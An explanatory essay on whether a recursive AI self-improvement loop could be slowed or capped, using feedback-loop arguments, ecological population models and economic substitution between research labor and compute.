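# Which negative feedbacks could bound a recursive AI self-improvement loop

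## The feedback loop and the ways it could be slowed

In a recursive self-improvement loop, AI systems do part of the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of that research or do it better. The loop was a thought experiment for decades, but it now also describes some of the work inside AI companies. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic, its developer, was adopting as of May 2026, according to the company's essay *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026). If the loop grows strong enough, it could compress years of progress into months, which is roughly what people mean by an intelligence explosion. It could also run down. The philosopher David Chalmers noted in *The Singularity* (2010) that most feedback loops in nature run down because they lack energy or some other resource, though he expected energy to last for many generations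 of machines.

### Once round the loop

A turn of the loop starts with code. An AI company needs software to prepare data, train models and measure the results, and AI agents (models that can run programs, look at what happened and try again) now write most of it. The next step is to run experiments. When someone has an idea for a training method that wastes less computation, an agent tests it on a small model. Anthropic gives every new Claude model a miniature version of this job. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks, so it repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code.

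After the experiment, someone has to decide what to try next, and AI systems are weaker at this than at running the experiment. Anthropic reports that Claude can match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose which goals are worth pursuing.

The ideas that survive testing raise algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that algorithmic efficiency has risen by a factor of 700 since 2019, measured by the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from that year. This is equivalent to growth by a factor of about two and a half each year.

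Efficiency also has the advantage of a natural unit, which intelligence lacks. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating scale, but Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of winning have grown exponentially. Ord (2026) uses this example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* to warn that whether progress looks "exponential" or "slowing" may depend more on the choice of scale than on the progress itself.

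The company trains its next model with the better methods and sets it to work on research, which closes the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways the new model can help. A more capable model can do a larger share of the research tasks. A more efficient one does more work per unit of compute on the tasks AI could already do, which is much like having more researchers.

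A self-improvement loop needs a way to tell whether each new version is better. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving systems and repeatedly found that the quality of the evaluator was the bottleneck. Training a model on its own output works where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, but the results degrade where no program can. Nearly all the systems in the survey improve against a fixed outside standard, and a person audits the outcome. A system that also rewrote its own standard would be much harder to bound, though few examples exist so far.

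AI self-improvement involves many loops that run at very different speeds. Ord estimates that a loop takes seconds for an agent that redesigns its own scaffold (the software around the model), months for better pretraining (the first and longest phase of training) and decades for a successor to the lithography machines that print today's chips. The very short loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to stop producing gains quickly if nothing else improves.

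### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The statistician I. J. Good set out the classic argument in 1965. A machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity would also surpass us at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity. It could therefore design a better machine, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

Even if all of Good's premises are true, one can doubt that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The premises establish that each machine can design a better one, but not how much better it would be or how long designing it would take.

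The loop could slow if each improvement led to a smaller one. The argument for an intelligence explosion needs a premise that Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which says that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He noted that this might fail if, for example, a 10% improvement led to a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series would design a better successor, but none would ever be more than about 21% beyond the starting point. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. He still leaned towards the thesis because fairly small differences between people seem to produce very large differences in what they design, and he gave Turing and the computer as an example. That is a decent reason to expect a large first step,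 but a weaker reason to expect the tenth to be large.

The time each step takes matters just as much. Ord describes a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI systems take over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and the formula gives infinite speed after four years. But if some other part of the work holds every doubling at two years, the same sequence of improvements gives ordinary exponential growth.

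A nuclear reactor shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes the pile of uranium and graphite in which Enrico Fermi's team started the first human-made self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly because a small fraction of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. If a pile had reached 1.0006 without the latecomers, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Either way a doubling takes a little over 1,150 rounds; the rounds are just more than a thousand times shorter. (Yudkowsky doesn't claim that AI resembles uranium, only that it helps to begin with a simple process.)

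Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time an AI self-improvement loop takes to complete one full turn. He proves that if this time can't fall below some minimum, capability can't reach infinity in a finite time, however large each improvement is. Growth could still be faster than exponential.

### Compute, feedback and elasticity

Almost every stage of the loop needs computing power, or compute, which a company uses in three ways. Final training runs produce the models it releases. Experiment compute tests research ideas. Inference compute runs finished models, including the ones that work as AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with experiments taking the rest. The AI workers' share was probably small then, but OpenAI said in July 2026 that the part of its research compute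 used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

A chip can't run an AI worker and an experiment at the same time, so AI workers compete for chips with the experiments they propose. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI systems reach expert level in this research at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Running that many would leave less compute for their experiments.

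Positive feedback is an effect of growth that raises further growth, and negative feedback is an effect that lowers it. The self-improvement loop contains both, and comparing them requires measuring how strong each link is. Economists use elasticity, the percentage change in an output that a 1% change in an input causes.

Suppose that training a model involves two procedures that each use 50 units of compute, and that AI agents are good at improving only the second. If they cut the compute it uses by 1%, the total falls from 100 units to 99.5, or by 0.5%, so the elasticity of total compute with respect to the second procedure's compute is 0.5. One can gauge a whole loop by multiplying the elasticities of its links. Whether progress can keep speeding up without more staff or chips depends largely on that product.

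The number does not stay constant, though. Once the agents have cut the second procedure from 50 units to 5, the total is 55, and another 1% saving on that procedure reduces the total by less than 0.1%. The agents' work has less effect even though they are as good at it as before. Cunningham and colleagues model this case and call the result a growth spurt, an acceleration that looks self-sustaining but then stalls because of the part that AI does not improve.

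### Three meanings of "bound"

"Bounding" the loop can mean capping the level AI reaches, capping the speed at which it improves, or only delaying the rise. The two training procedures can illustrate all three if we assume the agents make the second one free. If nobody ever improves the first procedure, the total cost stays at 50 and efficiency never exceeds twice its starting value. If human researchers make the first procedure 10% cheaper every year, the total cost also falls by 10% a year, however capable the agents are, so speed is capped but the level is not. If the agents learn to improve the first procedure after three years without progress, the obstacle only delays the rise by three years.

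These outcomes have very different consequences, and people who argue about "limits" to self-improvement often have different ones in mind. How reassuring a cap on the level is depends on how high it is. Ord lists several possible ceilings: the limits of intelligence itself, the energy of a single star, the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, and gaps in the training data. Some are so high that AI could improve by many orders of magnitude before reaching them. He adds that improvement may also stall much earlier, because of some limitation in the AI that began the process.

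Ord thinks the most likely cause of a cap on speed is a minimum generation time. Progress would then settle into a straight line if each turn of the loop adds a fixed amount of capability, or a possibly very steep exponential if each turn multiplies capability by a fixed factor. He sketches a plausible history in which automation first shortens the generation time, so growth accelerates. Growth then holds at a fast but steady rate and finally levels off, reaching the cap on speed before the cap on capability.

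Postponement is easy to mistake for either of the others. According to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. If the companies build the same capacity elsewhere two years later, the growth curve only shifts to the right. But when a quantity doubles every year, a two-year delay leaves it at a quarter of what it would have been on any given date. Distinguishing this from a lower ceiling requires observing the quantity over a longer period, because a single measurement is consistent with both.

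### The candidate brakes

Five constraints are often proposed as limits on the loop. Compute could run short if chip production can't keep pace with demand from training, experiments and AI workers. Energy could run short because data centers need power plants and grid connections, which take far longer to build than software. Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Experiments take calendar time, and a large training run can last three months or more. Ideas may also get harder to find, since researchers tend to pick the easy ones first and each further gain then takes more work.

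The need for human work could also slow the loop, as long as there are research tasks that AI does badly or that people insist on checking. People could also deliberately decide to stop or slow down. Chalmers thought unwillingness or active prevention was more likely to block an explosion than any technical obstacle.

Some of these brakes are feedbacks and others are fixed obstacles. If a training run has to last three months, for example, it takes that long whether the AI behind it is weak or strong. That allows at most four generations a year but doesn't limit how good each one is. The run matters more as everything else speeds up. If the other steps in a generation take nine months, the run is a quarter of the total time, but if AI cuts them to two weeks, the run is about 86% of it. Under Amdahl's law in computer science, the parts of a process that haven't sped up set the overall pace.

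An AI may also overcome a fixed obstacle. Yudkowsky points out that a capable agent looks for a way around whatever is blocking it, unlike the uranium in Fermi's pile, which could not get around the neutron-absorbing rods his team put in. For long training runs, Chan and colleagues mention two ways around: improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, and making training itself more efficient. They say it is unclear how far either can go.

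A negative feedback is a constraint that tightens because of the improvement itself. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, although the reviewers were no slower than before. The company now has Claude check every change as well, which should ease the bottleneck. Progress also makes new ideas harder to find, because each discovery uses up one of the easier ones.

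A fixed stock can also produce a negative feedback. Suppose better algorithms let a company run twice as many AI workers on the chips it sets aside for them. If the number of chips it uses for experiments stays the same, each worker has half as much compute for experiments as before, and a quarter after the next doubling.

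## Ecological theory: how crowding slows growth

AI workers that divide a fixed stock of experiment compute are much like animals that share a fixed supply of food, because each one gets less as their number grows. Ecologists call it density dependence when a population's growth per member changes with its size, and they model it with a small family of equations. Some of these equations lead to a ceiling on population size, others lead to growth that keeps speeding up, and one can produce either.

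The equations are easiest to compare as formulas for the per-unit growth rate, g = (1/N)(dN/dt), where N is the population size. A town of 1,000 that gains 20 people a year and a country of 10 million that gains 200,000 both have a g of 2% a year.

### From constant growth to a ceiling

In the simplest case g is a constant, g₀. Birth and death rates per individual don't depend on the size of the population, so it grows exponentially. Bacteria in fresh broth grow almost this way for a while. In the best conditions *E. coli* can divide twice an hour, which would turn one cell into about 280 trillion in a day.

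In the 1830s the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst added a ceiling:

g = g₀(1 − N/K)

Here g₀ is the growth rate when the population is too small for its members to get in each other's way, and K is the carrying capacity, the size at which growth stops. The equation describes competition for a limited resource in which each added member lowers everyone's growth rate by the same amount. Above K the growth rate is negative, so the population shrinks back toward K. The resulting S-shaped curve is called the logistic curve. *Delay Differential Equations in Single Species Dynamics* (Ruan, 2006) solves the equation and shows that the population approaches K from any starting size above zero.

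Suppose that g₀ is 10% a year and the population starts at 1% of K. After 24 years it has reached 10% of K, and its growth rate has fallen only to 9%. Without a ceiling it would have reached 11% of K, a difference too small to detect in a census with an error of 10%. The difference is clear after 46 years, when the population is at 50% of K but unlimited growth would have taken it to 99%. After 68 years it is at 90% of K, and unlimited growth would have taken it to almost nine times K.

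The height of a ceiling is even harder to estimate from early data. If the ceiling in this example were ten times higher, the population would be growing at 9.9% a year when it reached the same size, instead of 9%. The number of individuals added each year is also misleading, because it peaks when the population is at half of K and can double only once more.

All this depends on g falling in a straight line as N rises, and nothing in biology requires that. The theta-logistic equation has an extra exponent that bends the line:

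g = g₀(1 − (N/K)^θ)

If θ is above 1, crowding barely slows growth until the habitat is nearly full. Birds that each defend a territory might behave this way, since a newcomer has little effect on the others while there are empty territories. If θ is below 1, the first arrivals slow growth the most, for instance because they take the best nesting sites.

The Gompertz equation, named after a nineteenth-century actuary, has a logarithm instead:

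g = a − b ln N

Each doubling lowers the growth rate by the same amount, whether the population goes from 10 to 20 or from a million to two million. Growth stops when ln N equals a/b. Biologists often use this equation to model tumors, in which a shrinking share of the cells keeps dividing as the tumor outgrows its blood supply.

Early data give much more warning under some curves than others. The table shows how the per-unit growth rate changes on the way to the ceiling, scaled so that its value at 1% of K is 100.

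| Equation | At 1% of K | At 10% of K | At 50% of K | At 90% of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta-logistic, θ = 4 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 34 |
| Logistic (θ = 1) | 100 | 91 | 51 | 10 |
| Theta-logistic, θ = ½ | 100 | 76 | 33 | 6 |
| Gompertz | 100 | 50 | 15 | 2 |

A Gompertz population has lost half its growth rate by the time it reaches a tenth of its ceiling. With θ = 4, a population halfway to its ceiling still grows at almost its full rate, and growth then falls to zero over the last doubling. Steady growth is therefore weak evidence against a nearby ceiling unless we know something about how crowding slows growth in that population.

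Growth itself can also use up the scarce resource. Ruan describes work from 1963 in which F. E. Smith found that the growth rate of cultured water fleas did not fall in a straight line as density rose. Smith argued that a growing population eats more than a stable one of the same size, because it needs food to build new bodies as well as maintain old ones. The ceiling stays the same, since a population that has stopped growing doesn't need this extra food, but the population approaches it more slowly. If the extra food needed is large enough, the growth rate at half of K might be a third of g₀ instead of half.

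### Growth that rises with numbers

Crowding can also help. Ruan lists animals that hunt in packs, fish that school against predators, and parasitic insects that overcome a host's defenses only in large numbers. If the benefit grows in proportion to the population and nothing offsets it, growth is hyperbolic:

g = kN

Each doubling of the population then doubles its growth rate and halves the time until the next doubling, as in Solomonoff's toy model. The formula reaches infinity at a definite date (a finite-time singularity), and the time left is 1/g, where g is the current growth rate. A hyperbolic population growing by 2% a year would reach infinity in 50 years.

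Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, point out that the formula reaches infinity in a finite time if g rises with any positive power of N, however small. A smaller power delays this. If g rises with the tenth root of N, a population growing by 2% a year reaches infinity in 500 years, instead of the 50 it would take if g rose in proportion to N.

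No real population becomes infinite. Johansen and Sornette treat a singularity as a mathematical idealization that signals a change of regime, because something the formula leaves out has to take over before the predicted date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an almost exactly hyperbolic curve to human population, and the curve became infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. That day has passed with a little over 8 billion people alive (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

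In many species company helps at first and hurts later. This is the Allee effect, after the American ecologist W. C. Allee, who studied animal groups in the 1930s. Ruan gives a simple version in which g is a quadratic function of N:

g = a + bN − cN²

The term bN represents cooperation and cN² represents competition, which outweighs cooperation when N is large. With a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0.5, values that Ruan uses in a simulation, the growth rate is 1 when the population is tiny. It rises to 1.5 at N = 1, falls back to 1 at N = 2 and reaches zero at about N = 2.73.

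Anyone who watched this population only up to N = 1 would see its growth rate rise by half and might well fit a hyperbola to the data, even though the population would already be more than a third of the way to its ceiling. Acceleration shows that positive feedback is stronger than negative feedback now, but not that it will still be stronger one or two doublings later.

A stronger Allee effect also sets a minimum population size for growth. If a is negative, a population below that threshold shrinks because its members can't find mates or defend themselves. It grows only if something first lifts it above the threshold. A process like this can look impossible for a long time and then grow rapidly.

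### When the brake responds late

In all of these equations the growth rate responds to crowding at once. In 1948 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson dropped that assumption. His example was *Daphnia*, a water flea that carries its eggs in a brood pouch. The number of eggs depends on how much food there was while they were forming. By the time they hatch, other water fleas have released their own young, and the food may already be short. Hutchinson therefore made growth depend on the size of the population one delay (τ) earlier:

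g = g₀(1 − N(t − τ)/K)

A population that starts below K can overshoot it under Hutchinson's equation, but not under Verhulst's. Suppose g₀ is 10% a year, the delay is ten years and the population starts out very small. When the population reaches K, its growth rate depends on its size ten years earlier, which was about 53% of K, so it is still growing by 4.7% a year. Growth stops only when the population ten years earlier equals K, so the peak comes exactly ten years after the crossing, about 27% above K. For the same reason, the population keeps shrinking for ten years after it falls back below K, reaching a low about 13% below K. Later swings are smaller.

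Whether there are swings at all depends on g₀ multiplied by the delay. Ruan sets out three cases:

- If the product is below 1/e, or about 0.37, the population approaches K smoothly.
- Between 1/e and π/2, or about 1.57, it overshoots and swings around K, but the swings die out.
- Above π/2 the swings never die out, and the population settles into a permanent cycle.

With a delay of ten years, the two thresholds correspond to growth rates of 3.7% and 15.7% a year. So a delay that is harmless to a slow-growing population can cause boom and bust in a fast-growing one with the same ceiling. In Ruan's simulations, where g₀ is 0.15, a population with a delay of 8 settles down and one with a delay of 11 keeps cycling.

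The number π/2 comes from a quarter of a cycle, measured in radians. A population that swings evenly around K changes fastest as it passes through K, a quarter of a cycle after its last peak or trough. Under Hutchinson's equation, it changes fastest one delay after a peak or trough. The swing can sustain itself only if these two moments coincide, so the delay must be a quarter of the cycle. Cycles just above the threshold therefore last about four delays.

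This reasoning holds for small swings. The mathematician E. M. Wright proved in 1955 that the population settles at K from any starting size if the product is below 1.5, and he conjectured that the same is true up to π/2. *A proof of Wright's conjecture* (2017) proved the last remaining cases about sixty years later.

Populations that breed once a season respond to crowding with a delay, because this year's crowding can affect only next year's numbers. In a standard seasonal version of the logistic equation, a population that could grow tenfold in a year in an empty habitat eventually alternates between a high year and a low year. If it could grow about 13-fold, it cycles through four sizes. If it could grow 27-fold, it never settles into a regular pattern, even though the equation has no randomness.

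Delay doesn't always cause cycles. Ruan also considers a population with two brakes, one immediate and one delayed. If the immediate brake is at least as strong as the delayed one, the population settles at its ceiling however long the delay is. A fairly crude brake that acts early can therefore prevent cycles that a precise but late one would cause.

Hutchinson's equation is also only one way to describe a delay, and it does not model the food itself. *Relationships between the delayed chemostat and the delayed logistic equation* (2015) models the nutrients for microbes in a chemostat, a vessel with a steady inflow of nutrients, and finds that Hutchinson's equation behaves in a much more complicated way than the resulting delayed logistic equation. According to Ruan, fitting Hutchinson's equation to the 40-day cycles of laboratory blowflies gives a delay of about 9 days, when the real delay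 is about 15. The general lesson about fast growth and delayed feedback is more trustworthy than the exact thresholds.

### A ceiling that moves

So far K has been fixed, but people clear land, dig wells and invent fertilizer, all of which lets more people live. They also exhaust soils. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen put both possibilities into one model in *Population Growth and Earth's Human Carrying Capacity*, which appeared in *Science* in 1995. The mathematician Matt Miller restates it in a teaching worksheet, *Population growth and the earth's human carrying capacity*. The first equation is a version of the logistic in which growth is proportional to the room that is left, with s as a constant:

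g = s(K − N)

The second lets the ceiling move with the population:

dK/dt = c × dN/dt

The number c is how much one additional person adds to the carrying capacity. Cohen called it the Condorcet parameter, after the French philosopher who expected human ingenuity to solve the problems that growing populations create. Miller illustrates the idea with George Bush's line that each human being represents "hands to work, and not just another mouth to feed".

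What happens next depends on the room left, K − N. One more person takes up one place and creates c new ones, so the room changes by c − 1. If the population starts at N₀ and the ceiling at K₀, the growth rate is:

g = s[(K₀ − N₀) + (c − 1)(N − N₀)]

This is a straight line in N, and its slope has the same sign as c − 1. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, match the three cases to the classic growth curves. If c is below 1, the line slopes down and growth is logistic. If c is exactly 1, the room stays constant and growth is exponential. If c is above 1, the room increases with population, so growth accelerates and the formula gives an infinite population at a finite date.

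Suppose a population of 100 has a ceiling of 120 and is growing by 2% a year. If c is zero, it levels off at 120. If c is 0.5, the first 20 people make room for 10 more, who make room for 5 more, and so on, for a final population of 140. (Chalmers's series of shrinking improvements works the same way.) For any c below 1, the initial room of 20 is multiplied by 1/(1 − c), so the final population is 300 if c is 0.9 and 2,100 if c is 0.99. If c is 1, the population grows by 2% a year forever. If c is 1.5, growth has doubled to 4% a year by the time the population reaches 140, and the formula gives an infinite population after about 31 years.

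In terms of the three meanings of "bound", a c below 1 caps the level, a c of exactly 1 caps the speed but not the level, and a c above 1 caps neither. The outcome is extremely sensitive to c when c is close to 1. Raising c from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the final population seven times larger, and raising it to 1 removes the ceiling, yet the initial growth rate is 2% in every case. Finding c requires observing how the growth rate changes as the population grows, which takes time.

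A negative c means that each extra person reduces the carrying capacity. With a c of −0.5, the population in the example stops growing at about 113, below the original ceiling. DASIL, a data lab at Grinnell College that offers a calculator for the model, illustrates a negative c with people who use up natural resources at an increasing rate. It considers a c between 0 and 1 the most realistic for human populations.

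Cohen also let c vary, setting it to L/N, where L is a fixed number, so that each new person adds less capacity than the one before. Growth speeds up while N is below L (c > 1), then slows towards a ceiling once N passes L (c < 1). Stutz (2014), in *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth*, describes L as the population size beyond which another person no longer brings any economy of scale.

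Miller's worksheet uses Cohen's value for L, 3.7 billion people. It starts with a population of 252 million and a ceiling only slightly higher. At that population, each new person makes room for almost 15 others. The growth rate peaks when the population reaches 3.7 billion, about two doublings before the population levels off at about 15.5 billion. The same model thus produces a long acceleration that looks hyperbolic and then a ceiling, without any outside shock.

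Cohen's version is optimistic, as Stutz points out, because carrying capacity can never be lost once gained. Stutz adds losses from consumption that rise faster than the population does, because large populations deplete resources and fight over land and water. Past some size, each additional person then lowers the carrying capacity, and c turns negative without any change in the model's rules.

None of these equations has a term for a population that could keep growing but chooses not to. Cohen himself raised this objection to von Foerster's curve, telling Gibbs that it left out the possibility of people choosing smaller families, which is what happened.

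## Theory of limiting resources: from plant nutrients to research compute

The logistic equation combines every shortage into one number, the carrying capacity K. It describes how a population approaches this ceiling, but not whether more food, water or space would raise it. A similar question arises in AI research, which needs both workers and the computing power to run experiments. Automation could multiply the workers much faster than anyone can make chips. How much this would speed up research depends on how well extra labor can substitute for scarce compute.

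### The scarcest nutrient

The law of the minimum, usually credited to the nineteenth-century German chemist Justus von Liebig, holds that growth depends only on the scarcest necessary resource. Suppose a field has enough nitrogen for six tonnes of grain but only enough phosphorus for four. It yields four tonnes, and adding nitrogen makes no difference. Adding phosphorus can raise the yield to six tonnes, at which point nitrogen becomes the limit.

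The law doesn't describe how growth slows as the scarce nutrient runs low. In the 1940s the French biologist Jacques Monod used this curve for bacteria:

g = g_max × R/(R + H)

R is the concentration of the nutrient, g_max is the growth rate when the nutrient is unlimited, and H is the concentration at which the bacteria grow at half of g_max. They grow at 90% of g_max when R is nine times H, and at 99% when R is 99 times H. A population with plenty of a nutrient can therefore lose most of it and barely slow down.

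*The last generation of bacterial growth in limiting nutrient* shows how late a nutrient shortage can begin to slow growth. *E. coli* doubled about once an hour in broths whose nitrogen content differed almost a hundredfold. The bacteria with less nitrogen stopped growing sooner, and growth stopped abruptly. Each doubling of the population also doubles the total nitrogen it has used, so about half the supply remains one generation before growth stops.

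Nitrogen limited how large these populations became, but not how fast they grew. Held and Manhart (2024), in *Are microbes colimited by multiple resources?*, illustrate this difference with a car, whose range depends on fuel and whose top speed depends on drag and air intake. Chips limit research more like air intake than like fuel. A chip can do as many calculations tomorrow as today, so a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments a company can run in a month, but not how many it can run eventually.

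### Two nutrients at once

Under the law of the minimum, only one resource limits growth at any time. Ecologists have tested this by adding nutrients to lakes, seas and soils. *Global analysis of nitrogen and phosphorus limitation of primary producers* (Elser, Bracken et al., 2007) compiled 653 freshwater, 243 marine and 173 land experiments. The experiments compared how much plants and algae grew with extra nitrogen, extra phosphorus or both. Nitrogen alone and phosphorus alone increased growth by about the same amount, except in the sea, where nitrogen increased it more. In all three environments, adding both increased growth much more than adding either one.

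This is co-limitation in a loose sense, and it doesn't refute Liebig. Suppose the field has enough nitrogen for 4.2 tonnes instead of six. Extra phosphorus then adds only 0.2 tonnes and extra nitrogen adds nothing, but both together could double the crop. Elser and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that adding one nutrient quickly makes the other scarce, because the supplies of the two are fairly closely balanced in most places.

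Harpole, Ngai and colleagues (2011), in *Nutrient co-limitation of primary producer communities*, examined 641 of these experiments more closely. Each compared adding nitrogen, phosphorus, both or neither. They counted growth at least 38.5% above the untreated level as a response. The two nutrients reinforced each other in 54% of the experiments. Growth responded only to both together in 114 experiments, and to each one separately in 65. These two groups, 28% of the total, are co-limited in the strict sense. In another 141, one nutrient increased growth by itself and the second helped only when the first was also added, as Liebig's law predicts.

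The 65 experiments are the clearest exceptions to the law, since two nutrients can't both be the scarcest. The 114 might come from places where the two nutrients happen to be in balance. Harpole and colleagues still reject the law in at least one experiment in four, although the share falls from about 40% to about 25% as the threshold rises from 5% to over 200%.

One reason for the exceptions is that these experiments measured whole communities, while Liebig's law was meant for single crops. If some species in a meadow are short of nitrogen and others of phosphorus, adding either nutrient will help some of them. The mix of species also changes to suit the supply. Harpole and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis which found that communities become co-limited in this way even if every species in them obeys the law of the minimum. In the same way, each project at an AI company might be strictly short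 of either chips or people, but the company as a whole would gain from more of either. It could also move towards projects that suit the resources it has.

More recent evidence also favors co-limitation. Held and Manhart found that it was reported in 55% of 71 tests on microbes in natural habitats. In the laboratory, biologists have measured growth rates at different combinations of two nutrients, and most of these data contradict the law of the minimum. *Alleviation of nutrient co-limitation increases grassland biomass production, but not carbon storage* (2025) describes a 13-year experiment in which grassland plants grew most when they received nitrogen together with phosphorus, potassium and micronutrients.

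Some nutrients can also replace each other. For example, some marine algae can use either cobalt or zinc for the same job (Saito, Goepfert and Ritt, 2008), so a shortage of zinc matters much less if there is plenty of cobalt.

### One formula for all these cases

Economists describe the whole range, from Liebig's law to perfect substitutes, with the constant-elasticity production function:

F = (αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

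Here K is experiment compute, not carrying capacity, and L is research labor. F is the research effort they produce together, and α is the weight of compute. If we measure K and L in multiples of their present amounts, F is 1 today. Held and Manhart describe a formula that biologists recently proposed for nutrients, which has the same form but without the weights.

The exponent ρ determines how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually express it as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If labor becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute, a cost-minimizing company will use about σ% more labor per unit of compute. The formula becomes the law of the minimum at σ = 0 (ρ at minus infinity) and the multiplicative form F = K^α × L^(1−α) at σ = 1 (ρ = 0). When σ is above 1, either input can largely replace the other, as with cobalt and zinc.

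The table shows the factor by which research effort rises when labor grows and compute stays fixed, with the two given equal weight (α = 0.5).

| σ | ρ | Labor ×2 | Labor ×10 | Labor ×1,000 | Labor ×1 million | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
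| 0 | minus infinity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

F has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, because ρ is then negative. As labor grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and F approaches α^(1/ρ). The approach to the ceiling is a negative feedback. In every row but the last, 1% more labor initially adds about 0.5% to research effort. After a 1,000-fold increase in labor, another 1% still adds 0.5% if σ is 1, but only 0.2% if ρ is −0.2 and 0.06% if ρ is −0.4.

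Equal weights are a reasonable starting point, because AI companies pay heavily for both researchers and chips, which they wouldn't do if adding more of either barely helped. Held and Manhart describe a similar balance in evolution. Selection acts most strongly on whatever limits growth most, so organisms should end up about equally limited by all their resources. A sudden 1,000-fold rise in research labor would upset the balance, much as a large influx of nitrogen does in a lake.

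The example also assumes that the new workers take no chips away from experiments. If they do, research effort rises by less than the table shows.

### The dispute over compute

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, makes a brief case for a compute bottleneck in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. It thinks a self-improvement loop that improves only software, on a fixed stock of chips, would have about an even chance of accelerating if research needed only effort. But research also needs data from experiments. Among the kinds of software Epoch AI has compared, AI has had both the fastest progress and the fastest growth in experiment compute, each about three- to fourfold a year. If experiments and effort are complements, the acceleration lasts only until experiments become the scarce input and running more of them requires more chips.

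Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it borrowed one from American manufacturing, where σ between labor and capital is about 0.7. It says a value that low would end the acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. It adds that software tools and laboratory equipment have already automated a good deal of research without setting off an explosion. Epoch AI concludes that an explosion driven by software alone is unlikely by default, but it admits that all this evidence is weak and that σ could be 1 or more in AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated σ for AI research itself a few months later.

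Tom Davidson discusses this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, so unlimited labor could make research only about six times faster. Research could still advance far at that pace. For the loop to stall, ideas must also get harder to find. Davidson accepts that they do, but he doubts that we can learn much about σ in AI research from manufacturing.

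Davidson says that economists often estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, so applying their estimates to much larger changes requires extrapolation. In the table, doubling labor raises effort by 41% if σ is 1 and by 38% if it is 0.71, a difference that would be easy to miss in real data. Raising labor 1,000-fold gives more than six times as much effort when σ is 1 as when it is 0.71. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range, and σ may not stay constant across it.

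The past growth of compute is also hard to reconcile with a low σ, because the formula treats the two inputs alike. At threefold growth a year, experiment compute rises almost 60,000-fold in a decade. If compute and labor started that decade in balance, ρ was −0.4 and the number of researchers stayed the same, another 1% of compute at the end would add only about 0.01% to research effort. The number of researchers has grown too, but surely nowhere near 60,000-fold, and companies still want more chips. Defenders of a low σ could reply that the formula should count large experiments rather than raw compute. The models being tested have also grown, so the number of large experiments has changed much less.

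This matters for another of Davidson's objections, that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. The scarce input then grows along with the labor. If both inputs rise tenfold, F rises tenfold whatever σ is. This resembles Cohen's moving carrying capacity, in which growth raises the limit on further growth.

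More efficient algorithms don't let a company run more useful experiments at once if only experiments close to the size of the largest models are useful. When each experiment takes 1% of a company's compute, the company can run 100 at a time, however efficient its algorithms are. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from much smaller experiments. He also argues that algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past ten years, even though the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, which reduced the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run. This is decent evidence against a hard bottleneck, but it isn't conclusive, because the research workforce grew over the same years and could have hidden a tightening bottleneck.

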